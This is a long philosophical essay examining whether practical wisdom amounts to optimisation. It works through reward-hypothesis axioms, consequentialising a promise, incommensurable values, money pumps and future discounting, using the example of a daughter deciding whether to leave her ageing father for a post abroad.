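Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states when such scores exist. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain its four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. (Someone who simply cannot compare them breaks this axiom.)
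- Transitivity: her preferences never run in a circle, as Maurice's seemed to.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

If her preferences meet all four conditions, they determine the scores except for the zero and the unit, which the modeller can choose, as with a temperature scale.

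Psychologists have shown that people's choices often break these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that someone can have a goal and pursue it badly, so muddled behaviour does not show that the goal was muddled. This is a fair defence of the axioms as part of a standard, but it does not support the idea that people reason this way.

One natural way of protecting the father, setting a minimum for the care he can expect, can violate independence. Suppose the daughter wants the best career she can have, provided that he can expect at least four years of care. Plan A offers a career worth 200 and four years of care, and plan B offers a career worth 250 and no care. She prefers A, because B breaks her condition. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether she gets the plan she picks or a third plan, C, with a career worth 150 and eight years of care. If she picks B, her father can still expect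 four years of care, and her expected career is worth 200. If she picks A, her expected career is worth only 175. So she now prefers B, although the only change is that the coin might give her C instead.

Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal, and a similar one that violates continuity. These results matter because a modeller who wants to stop an optimiser from using unjust means will probably first think of adding limits. Limits that remove options before scoring fit the axioms, but a limit on averages cannot in general become part of a single score. In the daughter's case, following the axiom seems wiser than her choice, since her father will get either eight years of care or none, whatever the average is.

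### From a score for a life to a reward for each year

The four axioms yield a score for a whole life, but a Markov decision process needs a reward for each step. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a drawback of accepting it is that it excludes goals that people cannot compare or measure on one scale.

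Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms already make the hypothesis trivially true, because the modeller can define each year's reward as whatever that year adds to the score of the life so far. But the reward at age 60 may then depend on everything that happened before, and neither the woman nor the modeller could keep track of all that.

For a reward that depends only on the present step, preferences must meet a fifth condition, which the researchers call temporal γ-indifference. If the same year is added to the start of two possible futures, it may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends on the kind of year, but it may not change that difference in any other way, such as by reversing her preference. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are yearly rewards and discount factors for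 which the value of a life equals the reward for its first year plus the discounted value of the rest. This is the Bellman equation without the choice of action.

### Aims that no such reward fits

The fifth condition rules out some ordinary aims. Suppose a man wants to spend one of Christmas and Easter with his father and the other with his wife's parents, in either order. He has four possible plans, and he rejects the two that put both holidays in the same house. A modeller scores each visit by the holiday and the host, then adds up the scores for each plan. The two accepted plans together contain the same four visits as the two rejected plans, so the two pairs have the same combined score. The accepted plans therefore cannot both score higher than the rejected ones.

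Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) used an example with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* to prove that some tasks fit no reward defined on present states alone. They also described an agent on a grid that must keep moving in one direction, no matter which. No reward that depends only on the agent's position and next move ranks all four straight courses above every other course. When the researchers generated random tasks in very small artificial worlds, they nearly always found some that no such reward fitted, and the proportion of these tasks grew as the acceptable ways of behaving became less alike.

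They also proved that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If being a good parent is such a task, a modeller could not use one set of scores for it in every household.

Another of their examples involves a situation that never arises. Suppose two daughters both stay at home, but one would have left if her father had become bad-tempered, which was never possible. Since nothing that happens distinguishes the two, no reward can score them differently. Bowling and colleagues think this is the right result, because they understand goals as preferences about what happens. But practical wisdom is a settled ability, which includes what a person would do in other circumstances. The modeller can partly capture this by including even a small chance that the father's temper changes, because the daughters' policies could then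 have different expected scores from the start.

### The promise to her mother

The case of the man with two holidays is easy to model. The modeller adds where he spent Christmas to the description of Easter, and can then give a high score to going to the other house. The same method seems to work for a more serious problem.

Suppose the woman with the job offer promised her dying mother that she would look after her father. Nobody else knows about the promise, and it has no effect on his health or on what the post abroad would be like. The promise makes no difference in the model so far, because her present state is the same with or without it. But most people would say that it gives her a reason to stay. That reason comes from something she did in the past rather than from anything that staying would bring about. It also breaks the condition on time, because without the promise she prefers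 going, by 250 to 246, but with the promise in her past she may prefer staying.

To repair the model, the modeller splits her state into two, one in which she has made the promise and one in which she has not, and subtracts a penalty if she goes after promising. Any penalty above 4 makes staying the better choice. A penalty of 10, for example, reduces the score for going to 240. The reward again depends only on the present state, because that state now records whether she had promised.

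The record has to be selective, because even if each year could go in only four ways, there would be about a thousand trillion possible histories over 25 years. Someone has to decide, without help from the mathematics, that the state should include the promise but not the weather on the day she made it.

Philosophers call this general method "consequentialising". They start from a moral theory that judges acts by something other than their results, and construct a ranking of outcomes on which the right act always has the best outcome. In a 1993 passage quoted in *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011), James Dreier proposed taking the features of an act that are important according to the theory and to "build them into the consequences". An outcome then includes everything that would be true if the person acted, such as the fact that she had broken her word. In *Consequentializing moral theories*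 (2007), Douglas Portmore argues that the method works for any plausible theory.

Writing duties this way helps when the facts are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who uses the method only as a tool for applying decision theory to duties in such cases. Suppose the daughter thinks her mother may have released her from the promise during their last conversation. If she is 50% confident that the promise still holds, the expected penalty is 5 and she should stay. If she is 30% confident, it is 3 and she should go. A rule that people must keep their promises would not tell her what to do when she is unsure whether the promise still holds.

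With a penalty of 10, however, a good enough post can outweigh the promise. If the post were worth 11 a year, going abroad would score 265 even after the penalty and would be the optimal choice. Someone who thinks the promise binds the daughter whatever the post is worth will want a penalty that nothing can outweigh. Dreier's recipe allows for this by giving broken promises priority over every other consequence. But continuity then fails, because no benefit could make up for even a tiny chance of breaking her word. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder describes a version in which each person gives infinite disvalue to her own lies. An infinite penalty for broken promises would make every option that risked breaking one equally bad, so the daughter would have no reason to prefer a 1% risk of breaking her promise to a 99% risk.

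The modeller also has to decide how much weight to give each person's promises. Suppose both her brothers made the same promise and will keep it only if she leaves. If every broken promise is equally bad, she ought to leave, because one broken promise is better than two. Many people think she should still stay and keep her own. To reach that answer, the modeller must count her breaking a promise as worse than her brothers breaking theirs. According to the Encyclopedia, defenders of consequentialising justify the extra weight by saying that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

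### Where the method fails

Brown disagrees with Portmore about how far the method extends. He takes consequentialism's central claim to be that everybody ought to maximise one thing, the good. On that view, a single ranking of outcomes must pick out the right acts for every person in every choice. No such ranking exists for a theory that gives different people different aims, such as one that requires each person to keep her own promises. This limit hardly affects a model of practical wisdom, because the model can use a separate objective for each person, but two other limits do affect it.

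When someone has a finite number of options, maximising always makes at least one of them right. Suppose the daughter had also promised a dying friend that she would take over the friend's clinic abroad, and suppose it is always wrong to break a promise. Then she will do wrong whatever she chooses, but an optimiser would still give some option the highest score and treat it as right. Brown finds such moral dilemmas implausible, and thinks consequentialism is better for excluding them. Anyone who thinks a wise person sometimes sees that she will wrong somebody whatever she does will count this exclusion against the model.

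Brown's remaining limit concerns people who settle for what is good enough. He imagines a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the best option's well-being. When the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the option worth 80 is wrong because it falls below 96, which is 80% of 120. When they are worth 100, 80 and 60, the options worth 100 and 80 are both permissible. No single ranking can put 80 below 100 in the first choice and level with it in the second. This is awkward for the optimisation model, because the people Grossmann and colleagues questioned thought that reasonable people tend to accept a good-enough option.

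The modeller might reply that getting 80 when 120 was on offer is a different outcome from getting 80 when 120 was not, much as Maurice's evening at home depended on which trip he had refused. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, explains the problem with such replies. The proofs that preferences fit a set of scores assume that any outcome can be a prize in any gamble. An outcome that includes the fact that 120 was on offer cannot be a prize in a choice where 120 was not on offer, so the proofs no longer justify the modeller's use of scores.

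### Whether a good fit explains anything

Brown thinks these limits are good for consequentialism, since a doctrine that could absorb every moral theory would have no content. But the modeller can still fit a great many choices. If the daughter stays, he can set the penalty above 4, and if she goes, he can set it below 4. If she goes because she wants to hurt her father, he can give her father's distress a positive score. Choosing scores after the decision explains it no better than splitting outcomes at will.

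The Encyclopedia shows that other theories can use the same method. A follower of Kant, who holds that right acts show proper respect for humanity, could add that an act shows proper respect only when it maximises happiness. This Kantian theory would give the same verdicts as utilitarianism. A believer could likewise add that an act obeys God's will only when it maximises happiness. If the same choices can be described as maximising, showing respect or obeying God, their fit with the first description is no evidence that the chooser was maximising rather than doing one of the other two.

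Here too the modeller can avoid part of the objection by committing to a number in advance. If he learns from the daughter's other promises that she counts breaking one as a loss of 10, he can predict that she will refuse the post when it is worth 10 a year and accept it when it is worth 11.

Another objection applies even if every prediction is correct. E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 argued that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad only because breaking promises is wrong. If so, a theory that derives the wrongness from the badness has the explanation backwards. Portmore and others reply that these critics have it backwards, because people's reasons for acting come from their reasons to prefer one outcome to another.

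In the daughter's case, Carritt and Ross seem closer to the truth. The modeller had no independent information about how bad a future containing a broken promise would be. He chose the penalty by asking how strongly the promise bound her. A score reached in that way may represent her choice accurately, but it does not make the choice right, so it does not provide a standard.

### Scores for what is really good

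Up to now the daughter's scores have simply summarised her preferences. A woman who cared nothing for her father could score a year of looking after him at 0. Going abroad would then win by 250 to 150, and nothing in the calculation would count her indifference as a fault. Many philosophers have thought that reason can do no more than work out how best to satisfy a person's preferences. The one rule they accept without much argument is that people should take the necessary means to their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* (2003) explains that someone can comply with that rule equally well by giving up the end. If the daughter finds that looking after her father requires her to stay, she could comply by ceasing to intend to look after him.

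Wedgwood defends a version of maximising much closer to Aristotle's view. He argues that a rational person maximises expected goodness, of a kind he calls "choiceworthiness", rather than the satisfaction of her preferences. Suppose the daughter thinks a year of caring for her father is equally likely to be worth 8 or 16. She should then use 12, as in the original example, but 12 is now an estimate that could be wrong. If the true figure is 16, staying is worth 278, and a frank talk with someone who has nursed a parent might bring her estimate closer to the truth. The woman who scores the care at 0 has made a mistake, however consistent she is. This version therefore includes a true view of what is worth having, which the preference version leaves out.

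His case against the preference version depends on what "preferring" means. If it means liking, a sensible person can both like and dislike the same prospect, as the daughter may well do when she imagines the next eight years at home, and mixed feelings do not produce a ranking. If it means being disposed to choose, a rational person's dispositions can conflict, and her choice between two options can reasonably depend on what else is available. If it means judging one option better than another, preferences add nothing to her judgments of value. He also points out that the proofs require a complete ranking of infinitely many gambles, which no human mind could hold.

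The weak point of Wedgwood's theory is choiceworthiness. It seems reasonable to prefer a certain 100 units of some good to an even chance of 201 units or nothing, although the gamble is worth 100.5 units on average. Wedgwood thinks this holds for any goodness that we can identify before we have a theory of rational choice. Choiceworthiness therefore cannot be pleasure, success or years of care. He accepts that it must be a special kind of goodness, "tailor-made" for the theory.

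Brown similarly lets consequentialists define the good as what people ought to maximise. Such definitions do no harm if the daughter has some other way of judging what a year abroad and a year with her father are worth. If she has none, she must decide what to do before she can assign the scores, and the optimiser can only return that decision.

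## Settling the ends and putting them on one scale

The daughter's totals depended on a figure of 12 for each year of caring for her father, and an optimiser needs a figure like this before it can start. Many philosophers doubt that a wise person has one. Some argue that much of a wise person's deliberation goes into working out what her ends are. Others argue that ends as different as a career and a father's last years can't be measured in the same unit.

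### Working out what an end amounts to

Aristotle says that we deliberate not about ends but about what contributes to them. On a quick reading, this suits the optimiser, because someone supplies the end and reasoning finds the means. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai replied in "Deliberation Is of Ends", which *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* (Millgram 2001) reprints alongside Wiggins's essay on Aristotle. Kolnai thought that people seldom deliberate about how to reach one fixed goal. Serving one end usually requires giving up something else they care about, so in choosing the means they also decide how much each end matters.

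Wiggins can accept Aristotle's remark because he counts whatever would itself realise an end as something that contributes to it. He also stresses Aristotle's view that we wish for something because we think it good, rather than the reverse, so a person who specifies an end can get it wrong.

But if an end can take several definite forms, a person needs a non-arbitrary way to choose among them. Henry Richardson proposed one in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). Drawing on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, he argued that a person should specify an end in the way that best fits all their other ends. A trained eye for the situation helps them notice which of those ends are at stake.

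Suppose the daughter begins with only a vague wish to look after her father. She takes this to mean moving in and doing everything herself. After a fortnight he is irritable because she has taken over his kitchen, and he cheers up only when telling her what to do about the roses. She realises that she wants him to keep his dignity, and that she wants to remain his daughter rather than become his nurse. A paid nurse could do the washing and lifting but could not take her place beside him when the doctor has bad news. She concludes that looking after him means helping him run his own house for as long as he can, and making sure he does not face the worst moments alone.

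This does not yet settle whether she should take the post abroad, since one of her brothers might be the person who is there, but it changes what staying would involve. She has not found a cause of a result she could already describe, nor has she deduced anything from a rule, because "look after" implies nothing about kitchens. Richardson's test also counts against a convenient answer. Deciding that looking after her father meant telephoning on Sundays would suit her career perfectly, but it would fit badly with almost everything else she wants for him.

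An optimiser could use "best fit" as its objective only after the daughter had finished specifying the end. A modeller could list the possible specifications, score each for fit and pick the highest, but to score them he would need to know how much it matters that her father keeps his kitchen and that she does not become his nurse. She learned how much each mattered during the fortnight she spent specifying the end.

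### Paying to learn the objective

A defender of the model can reply that an optimiser does not have to know its objective at the start. It can treat several objectives as possible, give each a probability, and give up something to get evidence about which is right. Wedgwood's version of the theory already allowed the daughter to be unsure what a year of care was worth. The same reasoning can be used to work out how much she should give up to find out.

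The post abroad is worth 4 a year more than her job at home, which comes to 100 over 25 years. Suppose she thinks a year of care is equally likely to be worth 10 or 15. Eight years of care are then worth either 80 or 120, and the average is 100, so she has no reason to prefer staying to going. If she could learn the true figure first, she would stay if it was 15 and gain 120, or go if it was 10 and gain 100, for an average of 110. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 10 to find out, perhaps by taking three months' unpaid leave to live with her father before she answers. An optimiser that was certain of its objective would have no reason to take the leave, but uncertainty gives it reason to ask questions, try things out and take advice, which looks much more like wisdom.

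The calculation assumes that a true figure exists. In the *Introduction* to a Cambridge book on incomplete preferences, an economist argues that even a well-informed person facing clear options may have no best choice, because there may be "no bedrock of true preference". Economists often answer that a person's choices reveal what she prefers. But people who cannot compare their options often keep doing what they already do, without thinking it better. If the daughter stays at home for that reason, an observer cannot infer from her choice what a year of care is worth to her. Three months with her father might well settle the matter, but she could settle it by specifying her end during that time, in which case there was no earlier figure to discover.

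This is a serious problem for a model built from preferences, but less so for Wedgwood, whose view allows the daughter to be mistaken about what a year of care is worth. But she could be mistaken without there being one correct number. She would clearly be wrong to value a year of care at 0, and probably wrong to value it at 50, even if 12 were no more accurate than 13.

### What an optimiser has to measure

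Plato's art of measurement treated all goods as amounts of one thing. Nussbaum (1995), in *The Discernment of Perception*, defends Aristotle's opposition to it and separates several claims that people often accept or reject together:

- Metricity: in each choice, the options all contain some one value in different amounts, and a rational person compares them by it.
- Singleness: the same measure serves in every choice.
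- Consequentialism: acts are valuable only as means to the good consequences they produce.
- Maximising: the point of a rational choice is to produce as much as possible of the value in question.

Nussbaum derives maximising from Metricity and Consequentialism together. Her fourth claim is about what the single value is, and pleasure is the usual candidate. Someone can accept either Metricity or Consequentialism without the other. They might care only about consequences but think that consequences are good in several different ways, or they might find a single measure that applies to the acts themselves.

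Aristotle argues against all of them. People would want to see, remember and know things even if doing so brought no pleasure, and a good person may give up her life for a friend, along with all its future pleasures. Honour, practical wisdom and pleasure are each good for a different reason. In the *Politics*, he finds it absurd to weigh one person's height against another's wealth or freedom when deciding who deserves political office. He also argues that a man who acts justly only to win a reward has not really acted justly.

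Nussbaum argues against Metricity with the example of a choice between playing music and helping a friend. Suppose someone compares the two by a single measure. If the measure is artistic creativity, she overlooks what is good about friendship. If it is some third thing, such as efficiency, she overlooks what is good about both. A life without friendship also lacks something important, however much it contains of everything else.

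An optimiser maximises, but it needs only much weaker versions of the other claims. It needs a score for every option, but the score need not be an amount of anything the options share. Because the daughter's model adds up years of different kinds, its scores must also keep their meaning from one choice to the next, which is a formal counterpart of Singleness. An optimiser does not need Consequentialism if the modeller may count keeping a promise as part of the outcome, and it needs no view about pleasure. Nussbaum's argument about music is therefore convincing against anyone who, like Plato's weigher, thinks that options differ only in amount. It also counts against a procedure in which the chooser attends only to the score, but it does not refute a modeller who uses scores only to summarise her judgments.

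Aristotle seems to think that options can be compared without a common unit. Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, says Aristotle finds the idea of a universal measure absurd and denies that knowledge and money have a common one. Yet whenever a person has to act, she can ask which course would be better from the point of view of *eudaimonia*, or living well. Ruth Chang makes a similar point in *Hard Choices*. A lifetime's achievement plainly adds more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie does, though nobody can say how many times more.

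Incommensurable values therefore do not by themselves defeat the optimiser, provided that the daughter can still rank every pair of options.

### An improvement that settles nothing

The small-improvement argument, as Ruth Chang calls it, suggests that people cannot always rank their options. Suppose the daughter has thought hard about her father and decided that she could reasonably value a year of care at anywhere from 10 to 15. Nothing she knows or could easily find out favours one figure over another. Eight years of care are then worth anywhere from 80 to 120, and the post abroad gains her 100.

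1. Going is not better than staying, and staying is not better than going, because 100 falls inside the range.
2. The employer raises the offer, and the gain is now 105. The new offer is better than the old one.
3. The new offer is still not better than staying, because 105 falls inside the range too.
4. If staying and the old offer had been equally good, anything better than the old offer would also have been better than staying. So they were not equally good.

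An offer worth more than 120 or less than 80 would settle the matter. Between those figures, going is neither better nor worse than staying, nor equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career would not settle that choice either.

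Perhaps the daughter does not know which option is better. Ruth Chang replies with choices in which ignorance is not the problem. A patient might have to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. She has the authority to say which would be worse for her, and she could reasonably judge that neither would be, and that a slightly milder headache would not change that. This reply works better for the patient than for the daughter, who may be wrong about eight years she has not yet lived. But Chang adds that people can decide without complete knowledge. Someone can be certain enough for practical purposes that she turned off the kitchen lights, and she can be just as certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal.

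### Incomparable or on a par

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. The daughter has reason to choose each of them, and she may decide between them by what she happens to want. Ruth Chang objects that the daughter should not bring in her wants after comparing the options. If they are relevant to the choice, she should have counted them in the comparison, and counting them again afterwards gives them double weight. If they are not relevant, they cannot justify what she does.

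If Raz is right, whether wisdom maximises depends on what "maximise" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished maximising from optimising. Optimising, in his strict sense, means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, and the daughter has no such option. Maximising means choosing something that is not worse than any alternative, and she has two such options. Wisdom could still be maximising in Sen's sense, since a wise person would not take the old offer when the new one was available. But maximising would not help her choose between the new offer and her father.

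Ruth Chang thinks the options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. When two things are on a par, the difference between them has a size but does not favour either. Lemon sorbet and apple pie may be about as delicious as each other and still differ greatly in what makes them delicious.

Her argument that such things are comparable works by small steps. The gains from a series of posts abroad could fall gradually from 100 to 20. Staying is clearly better than the post worth 20, so the daughter can compare those two. If two very different options are comparable, a tiny rise in salary should not make them incomparable, so she can also compare staying with each better post, up to the one worth 100. The reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, and Luke Elson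 has argued that her argument depends on vagueness in the same way.

Ruth Chang also has a different view of what a wise person does when two options are on a par. If they were equally good, it would be reasonable to toss a coin, but few people would toss a coin between a father and a career. She suggests that when the reasons don't settle the choice, a person can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself a new reason for it. If the daughter commits herself to her father, staying becomes the better option for her, and remains better when the employer telephones again. An optimiser could act on that commitment once she had made it, but could not have reached it by maximising, because neither option was better until she made it.

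### Vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome accepts that cases like the daughter's exist but denies that they require a new relation. He compares them with borderline colours. Some orange shades are neither definitely redder than a given shade nor definitely not redder, and "better" may be vague in the same way. Each exact value from 10 to 15 for a year of care is one way of making it precise. The old offer is better than staying if that value is below 12.5 and worse if it is above. The improved offer raises the threshold to 13.125, which strengthens the case for going but does not settle the choice.

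Broome once relied on the principle that if A is definitely not better than B, and it is unclear whether B is better than A, then B is better than A. Elson refuted this with an example about holidays. He prefers large countries to countries that are not large, and does not otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome now concedes that the principle has exceptions, though he thinks Elson's example is highly contrived. Elson himself defends the vagueness view without the principle in *Incommensurability as vagueness*.

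Broome puts more weight on a puzzle about successive choices. His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and joining the Free French forces in Britain, but the puzzle applies equally to the daughter. On Monday she refuses the offer worth 105 to stay with her father. By Friday the employer will give only the original terms, worth 100, and she accepts them. Neither choice seems wrong on its own, yet she ends up with 100 when she could have had 105.

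Broome finds it hard to say what she did wrong if the options are incomparable or on a par, but he can explain it if "better" is vague. She was wrong to refuse on Monday if the eight years of care are worth less than 105, and wrong to accept on Friday if they are worth 105 or more. So she made at least one mistake whatever the precise figure, even though nobody can say which choice was wrong.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that we can settle a vague question by stipulation. If someone is a borderline case of baldness, we may decide to call him bald, and nothing remains to discover. But if the daughter decided to call staying "better", she would still have to work out what to do about her father. Chang also denies that the daughter must have made a mistake between Monday and Friday. She thinks part of the point of hard choices is that a person may reasonably change direction,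 even if that means losing something.

The point about stipulation is strong, though Broome's supporters could say that settling what counts as better feels different from settling who counts as bald because so much more depends on it. The two views may also be compatible. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, constructs a model that allows for both. Of these views, Broome's preserves the most of the claim that wisdom maximises, because on every exact figure some option is best or two options are equally good. But the daughter still has to choose without a fact about which figure is right.

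### Many scores at once

A modeller can represent the daughter without deciding who is right. He gives her a family of score sets, one for each figure from 10 to 15, and counts her as preferring an option only when every set ranks it higher. Every set ranks the offer of 105 above the offer of 100, so she prefers it. The sets differ on how staying ranks against the offers, so she has no preference there. Her preferences still satisfy transitivity and independence, because each set of scores does, and only completeness fails. The *Introduction* describes something similar in ordinary economic choices, where a person has a range of prices, rather than a single price, for a small amount of some good.

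This representation can guide her in cases where comparing outcomes one by one cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem from the philosopher Caspar Hare, which fits her case. A coin will decide between her father and a post abroad, and she can choose which of two arrangements to accept:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement X | a post worth 101 | staying, with 1 added for extra help in the house |
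| Arrangement Y | staying | a post worth 100 |

However the coin lands, what she gets from X is not better than what she would have got from Y, because both comparisons fall inside the range. Yet every set of scores in the family puts X ahead by 1 on average, which agrees with Hare's view that she should take the sweetened arrangement in a case like this.

Using more than one set of scores does not always give a clear answer. Suppose a third plan offers her four years with her father and then a lesser post abroad worth 45. If a year of care is worth 10, this compromise scores 85 and beats staying, which scores 80. If a year is worth 15, it scores 105 and beats going, which scores 100. Neither staying nor going beats the compromise on every set of scores, so a rule that forbids only options that some alternative beats on every set would allow it. But the compromise never comes top, because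 going beats it when a year of care is worth less than 12.5, and staying beats it at 12.5 or more. A rule that requires her to choose an option that comes top on at least one set of scores would therefore forbid it.

The modeller has to choose between these rules, and he can't determine from the family of scores which one a wise person would follow. Under either rule, the wise person no longer maximises any single quantity, and the optimisation model serves only to exclude some options.

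### Money pumps

Defenders of the full model also argue that anyone without complete preferences is open to exploitation. A money pump is a series of offers that leads a person, acting on her own preferences, to pay for something she could have kept for free. In the usual example, a professor's preferences among three contracts are circular. He pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the contract he started with, $60 poorer.

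In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to construct a money pump that works against incomplete preferences. The daughter's choices on Monday and Friday don't amount to one, because nothing forces her to accept on Friday. Gustafsson also thinks she could protect herself in such cases with a rule of precaution. Under this rule, she should not go on to a later choice that might leave her with something worse than she can have now and could not bring her anything she prefers to it. He then describes a series of offers in which this caution works against her.

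Suppose she has already secured the post worth 105, and a recruitment agent tells her the whole series in advance:

1. She can pay 1 to end the matter at once, leaving her with a post worth 104.
2. If she refuses, she can pay 2 instead, leaving her with 103.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the post for staying with her father.
4. If she refuses that too, she can either keep the post at 105 for free or stay with her father on slightly worse terms than before.

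She works backwards. At the last step she might choose either option, and one of them is worse than what she could have at step 3. Under precaution, she would therefore stay with her father at step 3. At step 2 she would be choosing between 103 and her father, and might take either. Refusing at step 1 could lead to 103, which is worse than 104, or to her father, whom she does not prefer to 104. So under precaution she pays at step 1 and ends up with 104, although she could have kept 105 by refusing every offer.

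The argument depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that only the options still open should affect her choice. Gustafsson treats an option she has turned down as a sunk cost that should no longer matter to her. But suppose she makes it a rule never to take something worse than what she has already refused. She will then not take 103 after refusing 104, or stay with her father on worse terms after refusing to stay on good ones. If she refuses the agent's first offer, she can only end up staying with her father or taking 105. Neither is worse than 104, so she has no reason to pay. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that money-pump arguments are not mathematical proofs and that the one for completeness needs an assumption that is probably false.

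Her preferences were incomplete when she chose her father over the post, because she did not already rank him higher and could have chosen the post without making a mistake. Her rule only makes her keep acting afterwards as if he ranked higher. The rule also resembles what people expect of a wise person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who keeps switching careers has misunderstood what makes a career worth having, because success in one depends on staying with it.

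Gustafsson also makes completeness less demanding than it sounds. A person needs only a way to rank options when she compares them, not a stored ranking of every possible pair, just as a calculator can add without storing every sum. The daughter has no way to rank staying with her father against taking the post. If Gustafsson is right, she ought to have settled on some figure for a year of care, but his argument does not determine which. Two women who settled on 10 and 15 would both be safe from the agent, but one would leave her father and the other would stay.

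## Deciding how much the future counts

Settling on a figure for a year of care does not settle the daughter's choice, because she also has to decide how much a year counts when it lies further off. With a year of care worth 12 and no discounting, going abroad came out ahead by 4. Everything she gains by staying comes in the first eight years, while the advantage of the post is spread over twenty-five, so even a small discount rate removes the lead:

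| Yearly discount rate | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 246 |
| 0.5% | 236 | 236 |
| 1% | 222 | 226 |
| 3% | 179 | 194 |

An optimiser who discounts the future at more than about 0.5 per cent stays with her father, while a more patient one leaves him. Anyone who thinks wisdom is long-horizon optimisation therefore has to say which rate a wise person uses, and why.

### What a discount rate can stand for

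Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in a year. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives three good reasons for this. They could invest the money and have more than $100 next year. If they expect to be richer by then, an extra $100 will matter less to them. And they might die before then, or something else might stop them from using the money.

None of these reasons involves caring less about next year. Someone has a pure time preference only if she gives less weight to later well-being itself, even when she is certain to get it and it will be just as good. Interest cannot justify that, because well-being does not earn interest. Growing wealth cannot justify it either, because a unit of well-being, unlike a dollar, is worth the same to rich and poor.

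The daughter's scores measure how good each year would be, so interest and growing wealth give her no reason to discount them, but risk does. Suppose that each year she has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident or illness that would end the good of either plan. If she weights each year by the chance of reaching it, the effect is almost the same as a discount rate of 1 per cent, and staying wins by 226 to 222. She would then stay even if she had no pure time preference, and a modeller who forgot the risk would wrongly conclude that she was impatient.

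Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, finds the same mistake in readings of the marshmallow experiments. The children knew they would get the better reward if they waited for the experimenter to return, but they didn't know when he would. A child who gave up after several minutes may have reasonably concluded that the wait could be long.

### The case for temporal neutrality

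Temporal neutrality is the view that when a good or harm occurs is not in itself a reason to give it more or less weight. Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He allowed people to favour the present when the future is less certain, or a later week if they will be better able to enjoy it. In 1928 Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician who founded the economic theory of saving, called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. John Rawls rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism but agreed with him about time, and considered equal concern for all parts of one's life a feature of being rational.

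The simplest argument for neutrality about time is that a pain hurts no less for coming later. Parfit, in *Rationality and Time*, tests this argument on an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares less about pains just because they are further in the future. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude, yet he often chooses a worse pain later over a mild one soon. A purely self-interested person will want to call this irrational. But a pain also hurts no less for being someone else's, and the self-interested person still cares less about other people's pains because they are not his own. Proximus can ask him why it matters who feels a pain if it does not matter when they feel it.

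Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, answers with an argument from compensation. If a woman has an unpleasant filling today to avoid an abscess next year, the person who suffers is also the person who benefits. If she suffers so that a stranger can avoid an abscess, nobody compensates her. Proximus might object that her present self gets nothing back from her future self either. Brink replies that a momentary self does not last long enough to act and then receive anything. Longer stretches of a life overlap, so each moment belongs to countless stretches, and it would be unclear which of them should be compensated. He thinks the whole person is a better candidate for compensation, especially since much of what people value, such as a career or a friendship, takes years.

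The argument from compensation works well for a choice that affects only the chooser. If the daughter goes abroad, her later career may compensate her for the years she did not spend with her father, but it does not compensate him. Neutrality can apply to his good as well as hers, and a year of his life should not count for less because of its date. But the argument does not show that her gains at 60 can make up for his losses now.

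Brink also explains that neutrality allows a person to care about the order of events. Someone may want her good years to come later because she thinks a life that rises from failure to success is better as a whole than one that falls from success to failure, even if both contain the same amounts of each. A model that adds up yearly rewards can represent her view only if the modeller lets each year's reward depend on what came before.

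### Relief that a pain is over

Parfit's best-known challenge to neutrality concerns the past. He imagines a patient who wakes in hospital and cannot remember whether he has had his operation. The surgeons cannot use an anaesthetic, but they give patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget. The nurse knows that the patient either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. In the patient's place, Parfit would much rather learn that he had the ten-hour operation, and he thinks most people would agree, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of pain.

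If this preference is reasonable, when a pain occurs sometimes matters, and neutralists need some other objection to Proximus. They might say that it makes sense to care less about the past because we cannot change it. Parfit replies that a prisoner who will certainly be tortured this afternoon cannot change that either, but does not feel as if it were already over.

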